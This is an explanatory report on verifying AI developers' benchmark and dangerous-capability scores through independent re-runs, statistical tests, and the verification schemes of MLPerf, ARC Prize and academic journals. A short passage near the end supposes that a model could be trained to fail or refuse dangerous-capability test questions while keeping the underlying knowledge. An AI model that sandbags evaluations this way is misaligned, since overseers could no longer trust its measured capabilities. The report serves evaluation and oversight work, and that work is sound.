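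Checkers can also stop early without meaning to. Someone who expects 70% and gets 62% will probably look for a bug, fix it and try again, but someone who gets 70% will probably stop. Repeated fixing and re-running under this habit makes agreement far too likely. In *ReproBridge*, Wang and colleagues did not let the people re-running experiments repeat valid runs to get closer to the published score. They could correct a faulty run if they recorded the reason, but a mismatch with the published score did not by itself justify a correction.

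### When a developer reports its best run

When s is 1.5 points, publishing only the best of ten runs raises the reported score by about 2.3 points on average, and publishing the best of five raises it by about 1.7. In Bjarnason and colleagues' data, the best of ten runs was about one to three points above the average. On a dangerous-capability test, a developer selecting runs this way would publish the lowest-scoring one instead.

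One re-run is very unlikely to reveal that a developer reported the best of several runs. It would flag the best of five runs about 9% of the time, compared with 5% for an honest single run. Even unlimited re-runs would flag the best of five only 12% of the time and the best of ten 22% of the time, because the model does sometimes get the published score.

A developer can accurately report the best of five runs if it says that is what the score is. *ReproBridge* treats a best-of-five score as a different statistic from a single score or an average, so anyone checking it has to do five runs, take the best, and count that as one observation. Presenting the best run as a typical one is a misstatement, and a checker without logs of every run needs several results from the same developer to detect it.

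### What many results reveal together

Suppose a checker re-runs 20 of a developer's results once each, and s is 1.5 for all of them. If the developer is honest, the positive and negative gaps should nearly cancel out, and the average gap should be within 0.9 points of zero 95% of the time. If the developer always published the best of five runs, the average gap would be about 1.7 points. By pooling the 20 results, the checker would detect this about 98% of the time, even though most of the individual gaps would be small enough to be explained by chance.

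The checker can also count how often the reported score is higher than the re-run score, which doesn't require knowing s. An honest developer's score should be higher about half the time. The best of five runs should be higher than a new run five times out of six, because the new run has a one-in-six chance of being the highest of the six. Across 20 results, an honest developer would have the higher score on 15 or more only about 2% of the time, while a developer that always reported the best of five runs would do so about 90% of the time.

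Pooling also magnifies the checker's own mistakes. If the checker's harness is slightly worse than the developer's, it will produce lower scores on every test and make an honest developer look dishonest. The direction of the gaps can help the checker distinguish a weak harness from selective reporting, because a developer that selects flattering runs will report scores above the re-runs on coding tests but below them on dangerous-capability tests. The checker can also run other developers' models through the same harness and see whether the same gaps appear.

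The checker should choose the pooled results at random. If the checker picks results because they look surprisingly high, many will be lucky runs, and the re-runs will score lower on average even if the developer did nothing wrong.

### Three verdicts

The equivalence test and the prediction interval together give a rule with three outcomes:

- The results agree if the 90% interval around the gap lies entirely within the margin.
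- They disagree if that test fails and the gap is outside the 95% prediction interval.
- Otherwise, the checker cannot tell.

With this order, a real difference that is too small to matter counts as agreement. "Disagree" means that chance is unlikely to explain the difference, though the true difference may still be smaller than the margin. The table shows how the rule works when s is 1.5.

| Margin | Developer's runs | Checker's runs | Agree if the gap is below | Disagree if the gap is above | Chance of "cannot tell" for an accurate score |
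|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 4.2 | 43% |
| 5 points | 1 | 5 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 11% |
| 3 points | 1 | 5 | 0.3 | 3.2 | 81% |
| 3 points | 5 | 5 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 8% |

If the margin is three points and the developer ran the test once, a checker who does five re-runs usually can't tell whether the scores agree within that margin, even when the reported score is accurate. Five re-runs are nearly always enough when the developer also averages five runs. The checker can calculate in advance how likely the re-runs are to give a clear result, and decide whether they are worth paying for.

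A checker who reports "cannot tell" should publish the difference between the two scores and its uncertainty interval, so that readers don't take the verdict as a hint that the reported score is wrong or as confirmation that it is right.

### Before calling a gap misreporting

Statistics can show that chance is an unlikely explanation for a gap, but not what caused it. Wang and colleagues separate a gap into random variation and a constant shift that comes from doing something differently. Averaging more runs reduces the random part and leaves the shift as large as before, whether the developer or the checker introduced it. Before accusing a developer of misreporting, the checker should ask:

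- Did the re-run itself work, without failed requests, cut-off replies or broken tools?
- Do both parties' scoring programs give the same score on the same transcripts? In one of Singh's experiments, changing only the rule for finding the answer in each reply moved a model's score from 23.2% to 56.6%, with no change to the replies.
- Did the snapshot, safety filters, tools and token budget match, or did the checker have to guess any of them?
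- Is the gap spread across the test or concentrated in a few tasks that share a fault?
- Is the reported score a single run, an average or the best of several, and do the logs include every run?
- Does the gap favour the developer? An error that makes a product look worse is probably an accident.
- Can the developer's own staff get the reported score again while the checker watches?

If the developer can reproduce its original score, the checker should compare the two setups piece by piece until it finds the difference. If the developer can't, and has no records to support the score, the checker can count it as misstated, like any other unsupported result.

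## What independent re-runs of AI results have found

Few people have published comparisons between developers' scores and their own re-runs, and most cover cheap public tests. Re-runs of these tests have mostly confirmed the reported scores. The best-known large gaps are in difficult mathematics, where OpenAI twice reported a score more than double what an outsider got.

### Eight developers on one science test

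Epoch AI compared the GPQA Diamond scores reported by eight developers with scores from its own runs in a standard setup, using the best model it had already tested from each developer. It took the reported scores from release papers, blog posts and model pages. It then tested whether each gap was statistically significant at the 5% level, treating its own score as the true value and its own standard error as the expected spread.

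| Model | Reported score | Epoch AI's score | Gap | Standard error | Overstatement with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 | 6.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 | 9.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | 9.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 5.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 | 7.3 |
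| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 | 7.6 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 | 7.6 |

None of the gaps was significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. It also found no evidence of majority voting, in which a developer asks the model each question many times and submits the most common answer.

The last column, which is 2.8 times the standard error, shows how much a developer would have had to inflate a score for the test to have a good chance of detecting it. This is about six points for OpenAI's GPT-5 and about nine for Anthropic's Opus 4.1, so the test could have missed smaller inflation. The test was also more lenient than necessary, because the standard errors appear to include variation from the choice of questions, even though both parties used the same 198 questions.

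Six of the eight reported scores were higher than Epoch AI's, and the average gap across all eight was 0.7 points, with a 95% range of roughly −1.2 to 2.5. Developers are therefore unlikely to have been routinely adding four or five points. But Mistral hadn't published a score, so Epoch AI used one from a third party that Mistral endorsed. Without it, six of seven reported scores were higher, and the average gap was 1.1 points. At least six of seven would be higher by chance about 6% of the time. If scores vary by about two points between runs, publishing the better of two runs would produce a gap of about this size. A slightly weaker setup at Epoch AI would also produce one.

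The comparison covers one test and one model per developer. That test, GPQA Diamond, is so cheap to re-run that inflating its score would be a foolish risk. The same developers might be less careful with results that outsiders can't easily repeat.

### Larger gaps on coding tests

Research teams often re-run rivals' models to compare them with their own. *dQwen3.5* (2026), which introduces a family of language models, re-scored four open-weight competitors and compared the scores with those the developers had published. Across 18 comparisons, the median gap was about two points, but two gaps on coding tests were about 13 points. For example, Dream-7B's developers reported 57.9% on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, and the re-run gave 44.5%. *dQwen3.5* attributes the two large gaps to differences in how the developers' scripts generate or clean up answers.

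All six re-runs on HumanEval and its extended version scored below the published results. On general knowledge and school mathematics, some re-runs scored higher than published and others lower. The developers may have tuned their coding setups to their own models, while the re-runs used one setting for every model. The team doing the re-runs also had a competing model to promote, so it had less reason to look for the settings that best suited its rivals' models.

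EvalEval's *A reporting layer*, a database of 134,652 published scores, found that results from different parties reporting on the same thing diverged 21% of the time. It also found that 78% of scores were missing at least one detail of the setup, most often the maximum answer length. Many of the divergences could therefore come from people running different tests under the same name.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

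OpenAI's announcement that o3 had solved over 25% of FrontierMath attracted attention in December 2024 because most rival models were solving around 2%, according to Crouse (2025) in *OpenAI's o3*. OpenAI's chart also had a shorter bar at about 7%, and the company didn't explain how the two bars differed. Mark Chen, a research executive at OpenAI, attributed the higher figure to "aggressive test-time compute", meaning that the model used a lot of computing on each problem.

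OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and on April 18 Epoch AI published a score of about 10% for the model. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised* quotes Wenda Zhou of OpenAI, who said the company had optimised the released model for cost and general usefulness, so its results might differ from those of the December version.

ARC Prize, another outside tester, has evidence that the two versions were different. It had tested the December model on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, and found scores of 76% with limited computing and 88% with much more. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (ARC Prize, 2025) reports that the released o3 scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model and that users couldn't get as much computing as the December version had used. ARC Prize ran both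 tests itself, so misreporting by OpenAI can't explain the drop. But OpenAI had trained the December model on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, which may account for part of that model's lead.

Epoch AI was not involved in OpenAI's FrontierMath runs. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three possible reasons for the gap between OpenAI's results and Epoch AI's: a more powerful internal scaffold at OpenAI, more computing power, or different problems. OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI's results come from 290.

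The change of problems can't explain the whole gap if the newer set kept the older problems. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers, so even if the model had failed all 110 added problems, it would have scored about 16% on the full 290. Epoch AI's token limit may also have widened the gap. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised the limit tenfold to a million tokens per problem because models were increasingly running out, which implies that the earlier limit was only about 100,000.

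Nobody has published a run that separates these causes. To separate them, an outsider would need the December model and OpenAI's scaffold, and would have to change the computing budget and the problem set one at a time. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI reported a real score for a model and a computing budget that customers never got. Even if every number in the announcement was correct, a buyer who read it as a forecast of the product's performance would have been badly misled.

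The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath became public only when the company announced o3's record score. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems, and can see the solutions to all but 50. A model that had learned some solutions in training would do well no matter who re-ran the test, so re-running the whole test couldn't show whether this had happened. A much lower score on the 50 held-back problems would be better evidence that it had.

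Many of the problems were also faulty. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 of them and removed another 12, which together made up 42% of the test, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. OpenAI and Epoch AI had both used earlier versions, so a faulty problem could have affected both scores in the same way.

### The earlier gap for o3-mini

A similar gap had appeared before outsiders could test o3 on FrontierMath. On January 31, 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported that o3-mini, a smaller model, solved over 32% of FrontierMath on the first attempt at high reasoning effort with a Python tool. OpenAI called the figures provisional. Epoch AI got 11% from the same model at the same effort setting.

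Epoch AI gave similar possible reasons to those it later gave for o3, and added "We lack full insight into their methods", according to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said in a comment on that post that OpenAI had let the model reason for far longer than users could. In OpenAI's results, o3-mini did nearly as well on the hardest tier (over 28%) as on the whole test, while Epoch AI found that the model at medium effort did much better on the easiest tier. Longer reasoning might help most on hard problems, which would fit Glazer's explanation.

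In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved 39% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with a public scaffold and 61% with an internal one. Because the scaffold can change a score this much, a 21-point gap on FrontierMath is less surprising. For that test, however, OpenAI gave only one score with tools.

Neither the o3 nor the o3-mini gap proves that OpenAI misstated a score, because OpenAI didn't publish its procedure in enough detail for an outsider to follow it. A checker judging either score could say that it was far above what the released model achieved in Epoch AI's setup, and that OpenAI hadn't supplied what was needed for a faithful re-run.

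### Reflection 70B

Outside re-runs led to a correction in one well-known case. On September 5, 2024, Matt Shumer, who ran the startup HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B, a version of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 with extra training. He called it the world's top open-source model and published scores to support this. Independent testers struggled to reproduce the scores, and some accused him of fraud. Users also noticed answers that seemed to refer to Anthropic's Claude, and suspected that the model's API was secretly passing their questions to Claude.

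Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data and hosted the API, published an explanation almost a month later. VentureBeat (2024) reports that he had found a bug in the evaluation code that mishandled replies from an outside API and inflated the scores on two mathematics tests, MATH and GSM8K. He released the weights, training data and evaluation code along with new scores.

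| Test | Original score | Corrected score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 89.9 | 90.9 | +1.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 55.3 | 55.6 | +0.3 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 91.0 | 89.0 | −2.0 |
| MATH | 79.7 | 70.8 | −8.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 99.2 | 95.2 | −4.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.1 | 87.6 | −2.5 |

The largest drops were on the two tests that Chaudhary named, which supports the account of a bug. That account doesn't obviously explain the smaller changes on the other four tests, though some are small enough to be due to chance. Yuchen Jin, whose company had worked to host the model, pointed out that Chaudhary claimed to have reproduced all but two of the original scores when at least four had changed.

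Chaudhary denied that the API had used Claude. A Reddit user raised a more awkward doubt, that Chaudhary could have spent the intervening month training a new model that behaved like the one people had complained about. Anyone can now run the released weights, but a re-run can't show that those weights produced the original scores. Publishing a hash of the original weights on September 5 would have let people check whether the later files were the same.

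Chaudhary admitted that the two had launched the model without checking that others could download and run it. A colleague might have found the problem before the announcement by re-running the model once from the public files.

### Partial checks since 2025

More recent public examples tend to check only some of the steps that produce a model's score. OpenAI ran its ChatGPT Agent on FrontierMath 16 times and Epoch AI graded the answers, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*. This guards against generous grading, but like any re-scoring of saved answers, it doesn't guard against the developer switching models or discarding runs.

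Other researchers have re-run only the grading. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to re-grade nine models' saved answers on 22 cybersecurity tasks, which GPT-5.4 had originally graded. The two graders agreed on 99.6% of the verdicts. GPT-5.4 was also one of the models tested, and it scored its own answers only 0.22 points higher than Sonnet scored them. Changing the grader apparently makes little difference on these tasks, so anyone whose re-run of them gives a very different score from the reported one should first check how the model produced its answers.

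Independent tests can also be less reliable when testers rush to publish at a model's launch. In July 2025, Epoch AI ran Grok 4 on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The model's developer, xAI, paid Epoch AI and provided computing credits, but Epoch AI had full control over publication. Network errors and timeouts affected eight of the 48 problems, and Epoch AI generally had to count those as wrong. Grok 4 solved one problem, for a score of 2%. If it had solved all eight affected problems as well, which is unlikely, it would have scored 19%. A developer could reasonably object to a finding of misreporting based on a run like that.

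### Re-runs of dangerous-capability results

Few re-runs of dangerous-capability results are public, and there seems to be no published case of an outsider repeating such a test in the developer's own setup and comparing the scores. The known examples mostly involve outsiders who used better tools or more attempts. Meta's researchers reported a 5% success rate on one set of cyber tests, and others got 100% on the same tests with better elicitation. On part of RE-Bench, a test of AI research skill, Anthropic got 0.21 from a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whereas METR had earlier got 0.51. Anthropic cautioned that the two scores weren't directly comparable.

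In both cases, outsiders got a higher score, as one would expect if developers put less effort into eliciting dangerous capabilities than into winning coding tests. But critics of the companies picked these examples because they looked bad, so the examples don't show how common the problem is. They also don't show that the original numbers were false. Meta's setup could have produced the 5% it reported, and the higher score on those tests didn't mean that the model was dangerous.

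Developers sometimes change their own results by scoring them differently. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, which a faithful re-run would have confirmed, but got about 0.72 when it recalculated the score to allow several attempts.

### How rare re-runs are

Checks of developers' own scores are hard to find, even though 92% of the scores in EvalEval's database come from third parties and only 8% from developers. A third-party score checks a developer's claim only if both tested the same model in much the same way. Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis test many models after release, but *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* notes that people cite other numbers more often.

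*The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight language models and found that only eight included any third-party evaluation. For eight of the 40, developers had re-run all the models they used for comparison in one setup, while for 22 they had copied at least some of those scores from other reports. An error in a published score can therefore spread into later comparisons without anyone testing the model again.

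In the fast-growing field of recursive self-improvement, where an AI system repeatedly makes changes meant to improve itself, researchers seldom repeat even their own experiments. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reports that in 14% of a random sample of 29 studies, researchers had run the whole process at least twice and evaluated the results separately from the scores that guided the process. The 95% range was 5% to 31%. Among all 90 studies that described their own system as self-improving, the figure was 22%.

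The 14% is probably the more reliable figure, although it comes from only four studies. An AI assistant and a human each coded the sample independently, and a third reader settled their 177 disagreements, siding with the human 174 times. Most of the larger set had only the AI's coding. Both figures include cases where authors repeated their own work, so the share of these results that outsiders have re-run is presumably lower.

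### When the numbers are right and the conclusion is not

Some critics think that checking scores misses the main problem with developers' safety reports. They believe the scores are mostly accurate, but that the reports don't explain why those scores mean a model is safe. In 2025, for example, OpenAI concluded that its models lacked dangerous cyber capabilities partly because they didn't do well enough on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges. Its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI didn't say what percentage would have changed its conclusion. Google DeepMind published six multiple-choice results as evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't give enough help with weapons of mass destruction to cross the company's threshold, but didn't compare them with human experts' scores.

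Capability claims can have the same weakness. In *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, Epoch AI judged some of xAI's launch charts misleading because they included scores that Grok 4 got using a Python tool on two contests that students take by hand. Re-running Grok 4 with Python could have confirmed those scores without revealing that the comparison was unfair. Epoch AI found the problem by considering what the contests were meant to measure. It still thought xAI's overall conclusion stood.

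The critics are right that a re-run can't show whether a model that solves 70% of the challenges is safe. That question needs a review of the method. But a re-run with strong elicitation can test part of the safety argument. If OpenAI concluded that the model was safe because it failed 30% of the challenges, and a checker with better tools got the same model to solve 95%, the company would need another reason to call it safe.

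A missing threshold also makes the re-run harder to judge, because the checker can't tell how large an error must be to matter until the developer says what score would have changed its decision.

The critics also assume that developers' reported numbers are mostly accurate, but this has much less support for safety results than for coding or science scores. The best evidence comes from tests like GPQA Diamond, which outsiders can repeat cheaply. Hardly anyone outside the companies has checked the dangerous-capability scores that the critics are willing to accept.

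## How two AI benchmark organisations re-run submitted results

Two organisations routinely check submitted AI results, although neither deals with safety. MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs MLPerf, a set of benchmarks that measure how fast computers run AI models. An MLPerf auditor repeats a company's test on the company's machine. The ARC Prize Foundation owns the ARC-AGI puzzles and certifies scores on them under the name ARC Prize Verified. The foundation runs the submitted system on puzzles that it has kept secret.

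### How MLPerf guards against cheating

MLPerf Inference measures how fast trained models answer. For example, a chip maker might report that its machine classifies 1,000 images per second. In the closed division, which is meant for direct comparison, every company runs an equivalent version of the same model. Rounding a model's numbers coarsely can make it faster but less accurate, so for most models the rules allow at most a 1% loss of accuracy. A record 24 organisations took part in the April 2026 round (Kanter, 2026, *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0*).

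MLCommons supplies the program that sends the questions and times the answers. The companies write most of the other software, which gives them many ways to cheat. Reddi, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *MLPerf Inference Benchmark*, describe four tests for this:

- Stored answers. The program sometimes sends the same image twice, and a machine could look fast by reusing its earlier answer, which is called caching. The test times one run without repeated images and one with them. If the run with repeats is much faster, the machine is probably caching.
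- Careless answers. A speed run doesn't normally save the answers, so a machine could rush them. The test saves a random sample and compares it with the answers from a separate accuracy run.
- Tuning to the official order. A random seed determines which questions arrive when. The test changes the seed and measures the speed again.
- Tuning to the official questions. The test swaps in a different data set and measures speed and accuracy on that.

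The test for careless answers would also be useful for AI evaluations. A checker who suspects that a provider recognises a benchmark could send some of its questions again from an ordinary account, in a different context, and compare the answers.

As of May 2024, MLPerf's submission rules required companies to run some compliance tests themselves and explain any failure. The number of tests varied by model. ResNet-50, an old image classifier, needed three, the language model Llama 2 70B needed one, and GPT-J, another language model, needed none.

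### Review by competitors

Before MLCommons publishes results, each submitting company must review at least one other company's submission and may inspect all the results and code. A committee made up mostly of the submitting companies rules on objections. Companies can vote on their own submissions because their competitors vote too. The committee can exclude a submission as deceptive by a two-thirds vote.

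This works because each company loses sales if a rival exaggerates its results. In the first round, in 2019, Reddi and colleagues found about 40 issues in roughly 180 closed-division results and released only 166 of those results. Some machines had missed the accuracy or speed requirements, and some companies had misread the rules. Automatic checks caught many of the problems, so only about three engineers had to examine the submissions closely.

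During peer review, the MLPerf committee can let a mistake stand if fixing it would change performance by less than 2% and wouldn't affect the ranking. The 2% threshold is sometimes a useful guide to what MLPerf considers material, but it isn't a tolerance for re-runs. The threshold is 5% for disputes about results that are already public.

### The MLPerf audit

Reviewers read code and logs, but an auditor gets to use the machine. Jiang, in *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines*, last updated in October 2022, describes a process that takes between four hours and several days:

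1. The auditor and the company sign a confidentiality agreement.
2. The company connects the auditor to the machine, which can be done remotely.
3. The auditor checks that the software matches the submission. Only systems that customers can already buy or rent are open to audit.
4. The auditor picks the benchmarks to re-run, which can be any of them, all of them or a random selection.
5. The auditor runs them and checks that the results are "reasonably close" to the submitted ones.
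6. The auditor writes a report that includes the company's responses.

The auditor may also investigate anything else that seems suspicious. The auditor chooses the benchmark, so the company can't prepare only one. Remote access weakens the audit, because an auditor who never sees the machine has to trust, at least partly, that the hardware is what the company says it is. Someone testing a closed AI model similarly has to trust that the API is serving the model it names.

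MLPerf shares the committee's deliberations and decisions only with its members and that round's submitters, so outsiders can't easily learn how often an audit or review has made a company withdraw a result. That number would help anyone designing a similar scheme.

*MLPerf Mobile*, the version for phones and laptops, was stricter and had every result independently re-run, according to *MLPerf Mobile Inference Benchmark* (2020). The auditors examined the logs, models and code, built the company's app, installed it on a factory-reset device, and accepted the company's result if their own was within 5% of it. Phones slow down when they get hot, so the rules also required a room temperature between 20 and 25°C and recommended breaks for cooling.

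### How ARC Prize verifies a score

ARC Prize started its verification programme because developers and third parties reporting their own scores often used different puzzles and prompts. ARC Prize counts a score as verified only if it comes from the hidden puzzles.

Under ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy*, the foundation chooses which commercial models to test. The developer's API must earn more than $10 million a month, because ARC Prize assumes that a model with many paying customers is good at more than one kind of puzzle. ARC Prize runs each test once and caps the cost at $10,000 per run, although it has exceeded the cap for at least one important model. It also requires the developer not to keep the puzzles, a condition that delayed its tests of Fable 5.

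AI companies help fund ARC Prize, which could compromise its independence. Its main protection is a deadline to publish results within 30 days of finishing a test, or of the model's release if the model wasn't yet public. Sponsors can't delay or edit the results. Staff and board members with a personal interest in a company stay out of decisions about its models. An academic panel reviews the method but not every result.

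Anyone else can post a score on a separate community leaderboard. ARC Prize doesn't normally verify these scores, but its board picks a few extraordinary claims to check. The entrant has to publish the whole solution and package it to run with one click in under 12 hours. ARC Prize reads the code, partly to make sure it won't leak the hidden puzzles, then runs it on those puzzles instead of the public ones. For a new verified high score, it refunds up to $2,500 of the costs.

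ARC Prize accepts the new score only if it is close enough to the score on the public puzzles. The allowed gap depends on the benchmark version.

| Version | Largest accepted gap | How the two sets of puzzles differ |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 10 points | The public puzzles are easier, so public scores should be higher |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3 points | The two sets are closely matched |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 15 points | The public games are harder, so hidden scores should be higher |

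ARC Prize investigates if it has reason to believe that somebody targeted the hidden puzzles or otherwise manipulated a result. It can remove the result, announce the removal publicly, and ban the offender from future tests, permanently if necessary.

### Whether the tolerances make sense

MLPerf's percentages are relative, so 5% of 1,000 images per second is 50 images per second. Computer speeds are fairly steady. In *Nvidia Dominates MLPerf Inference, Qualcomm also Shines, Where’s Everybody Else?* (Russell, 2022), an Nvidia manager describes a 2% slowdown as "almost within the range" of expected variation. Speeds vary more between machines. The Decoder reports that in a 2026 round, nine companies using AMD's chips got scores within 4% of AMD's own.

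Suppose 95% of a machine's runs fall within 2% of its average. Two honest runs would then differ by more than 2.8% only one time in 20, and by more than 5% less than one time in 2,000. With a 5% tolerance, an honest company would therefore almost never fail, but a company that overstated its speed by 3% would pass about 92% of the time. This tolerance is generous for a re-run on the same machine, but easier to defend for phones, where the auditor may have a different handset and heat adds variation.

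ARC Prize's ranges have to allow for more than run-to-run variation, because the public and hidden puzzles are different and a system may happen to be better at one set.

Judged this way, the 3-point range for ARC-AGI-2 looks too narrow. Suppose each set has 120 puzzles, the sets are perfectly matched, and a system's result on a fifth of the puzzles is a coin toss. Run-to-run variation alone would then put the two scores more than three points apart about 30% of the time, and a 95% range would be nearly six points either way. If the sets were two random draws from a large pool, and the system could solve half of that pool, the range would be almost 13 points either way. The right range probably lies between the two, because ARC Prize has matched the sets for difficulty but can't match them for every system. Many honest entrants could fail this check if ARC Prize applies it mechanically.

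By the same reasoning, the 15-point range for ARC-AGI-3 isn't especially wide. Opus 4.8's run used 55 games. If both sets had that many, and a system won or lost each game with even odds, the gap could reach 19 points by chance, though partial credit would reduce this. The problem is that ARC Prize centres the range on zero, accepting a gap of up to 15 points in either direction, even though it expects hidden scores to be higher.

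For example, a system that hasn't been tuned to the public games might score 40% on them and 50% on the hidden ones. If its makers then tuned it until it scored 60% on the public games, the hidden score would stay at 50%, and the 10-point gap would still count as good agreement. Tuning could add as much as 25 points to the public score before the system failed the check. Measuring the gap from the usual difference between the sets, instead of from zero, would catch this sooner. The damage is limited, however, because the verified score is the hidden one, which the tuning hasn't raised.

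### What a hidden test adds to a re-run

A system that does well only on questions its developers have seen will do just as well when those questions are repeated, but a hidden test can expose the problem.

*Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) audited programming contests run by the group GPU MODE, in which entrants write fast code for standard calculations on graphics chips. It examined the top five entries in each of four rounds. All 20 passed the cases that had determined their scores, so an exact re-run would have confirmed every result, but 18 failed on further inputs. Some of those inputs were designed to probe weak points, so the failures don't mean that the code would usually fail in ordinary use.

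The original score can be accurate even if the system scores lower on hidden questions. If a system scores 60% on public puzzles and 35% on hidden ones, the 60% may be correct for the public puzzles, but it isn't a reliable measure of general ability.

Hidden questions are also harder for outsiders to inspect, and even expert-written questions can be faulty, as some of FrontierMath's were. *TRUCE* (2024) suggests letting an auditor pick questions at random and see only those. If 5% of a large set were faulty, a sample of 100 would almost certainly include at least one faulty question. A dishonest owner could swap in better questions after learning which ones the auditor wanted, so the owner should first publish a hash of every question. The auditor would have to keep the 100 questions secret, or the owner would have to retire them.

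### What safety checkers could copy

MLCommons and ARC Prize get cooperation largely because companies want their results listed and both bodies can refuse to list them. Chip makers want their machines in the MLPerf tables, and AI companies want a place on ARC Prize's leaderboard. But a developer that writes its own bioweapons test can publish the score without anyone's permission, and it might be glad to be left off a public ranking of dangerous capabilities. Refusing to list a safety result would work only if something else depended on the listing, such as a regulator's approval or a large customer's contract.

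Copying MLPerf's labels would be easier. A company may advertise an MLPerf score that hasn't been reviewed, but MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require a legible footnote stating that MLCommons hasn't verified it. System cards could likewise state whether each score has been independently verified, which would at least show readers how few an outsider has checked.

Review by competitors would probably work badly for AI safety tests. Chip makers have good reason to expose each other's exaggerations, but AI companies may all prefer lenient tests. AI companies also shouldn't share test questions about making weapons with each other.

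Hidden questions would still be useful for dangerous-capability tests, but the checker would look for the opposite pattern, higher scores on hidden questions than on known ones. A developer gains nothing by training its model to answer known bioweapons questions well, but it might, deliberately or not, train the model to fail or refuse them while leaving the underlying knowledge intact. ARC Prize's cost cap would suit these tests poorly, since $10,000 may not buy enough computing to show what a model can do on long cyberattack tasks.

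MLPerf also lets a company submit a "preview" result for a product that isn't on sale yet, but the company must later submit the finished product, usually in the next round at least 140 days later. If the finished product doesn't match the preview, allowing for noise, MLPerf marks the preview as invalid. Under a similar rule, OpenAI's 25% for the December version of o3 would have stood only if the o3 that customers received in April had matched it.

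## How academic journals check that published numbers can be reproduced

Some academic journals can refuse to publish a result, just as MLCommons and ARC Prize can refuse to list one. Before publication, a data editor at these journals has someone outside the author team run the authors' code on their data and compare the output with the paper. A paper that passes is computationally reproducible. Replication is a harder test, in which researchers collect new data and see whether they reach the same finding.

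### The American Economic Association's check

The American Economic Association (AEA) publishes eight journals. It has required authors to share their data and code since 2004, but for years it did not routinely run the code. In 2018 it appointed Lars Vilhuber of Cornell University as its first data editor, and a lab that Vilhuber set up at Cornell began checking papers in 2019. Vilhuber, Son and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching for large-scale Reproducibility Verification*, describe the procedure:

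1. A journal accepts a paper on condition that it passes the check. The authors deposit their code, their data and a "README" file. Under the American Economic Association's *Data and Code Availability Policy*, the README lists the software and running time and explains which program produces which table.
2. The lab gives the case to the next available student, usually an undergraduate. Before running anything, the student checks whether the code looks complete and where the data came from. This can take a long time, because some papers combine several dozen data sets.
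3. The student runs the code, following the README as closely as possible, and compares the output with the paper. The student has no contact with the authors.
4. The student writes a report on any discrepancies. A more experienced student reviews it, then the data editor does.
5. The authors make corrections and resubmit. The same student usually checks the new version.
6. The data editor approves the package, and the paper goes to the copy-editors.

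The AEA Data Editor's *Guidance on testing replicability of code* lists four possible verdicts. "Accept" means that nothing needs to change. "Accept with changes" covers small faults, such as a minor bug or a few slightly wrong numbers in a table. "Conditional accept" means that the authors must make major changes and pass another check. "Revise-and-resubmit" is for problems that might affect the decision to publish, such as numerical differences large enough to change the paper's conclusions.

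The lab handles about 400 articles a year. According to the AEA Data Editor, the lab has received 2,791 manuscripts since 2018 and written 4,470 reports, or 1.6 per manuscript. *Process Data from Reproducibility Service* (Vilhuber 2025) counts 56 people who worked in the lab during the year to November 2025. New students get about 20 hours of training. *Practical Training in Reproducible Methods for Undergraduates* (Vilhuber, Sachdev and Nizard) reports that students learn many of the skills within about five articles.

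The median time to full acceptance is four to six weeks, and a case usually stays with a student for 10 to 14 days of that. In 2022, students started at $13.45 an hour and worked at most ten hours a week during term, so a typical case costs no more than about $270 in student wages, not counting supervisors or computing. The data editor still expects the AEA to cut the budget.

Other journals use outside checkers. *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (2018) describes how the *American Journal of Political Science* contracted a third party to verify that authors' data and code produce the reported results. The third party was the Odum Institute at the University of North Carolina. The French agency cascad is independent of any journal, and researchers can ask it for a certificate before they submit a paper. Odum and cascad both rely mainly on graduate students and professionals.

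Who orders the check matters more than who runs the code. A journal that orders the check applies it to every accepted paper. Researchers who order their own reproducibility certificate can choose which paper to have checked, and can probably avoid disclosing a failure. AI developers who hire their own assessors have the same freedom.

### Reproduction rates with and without enforcement

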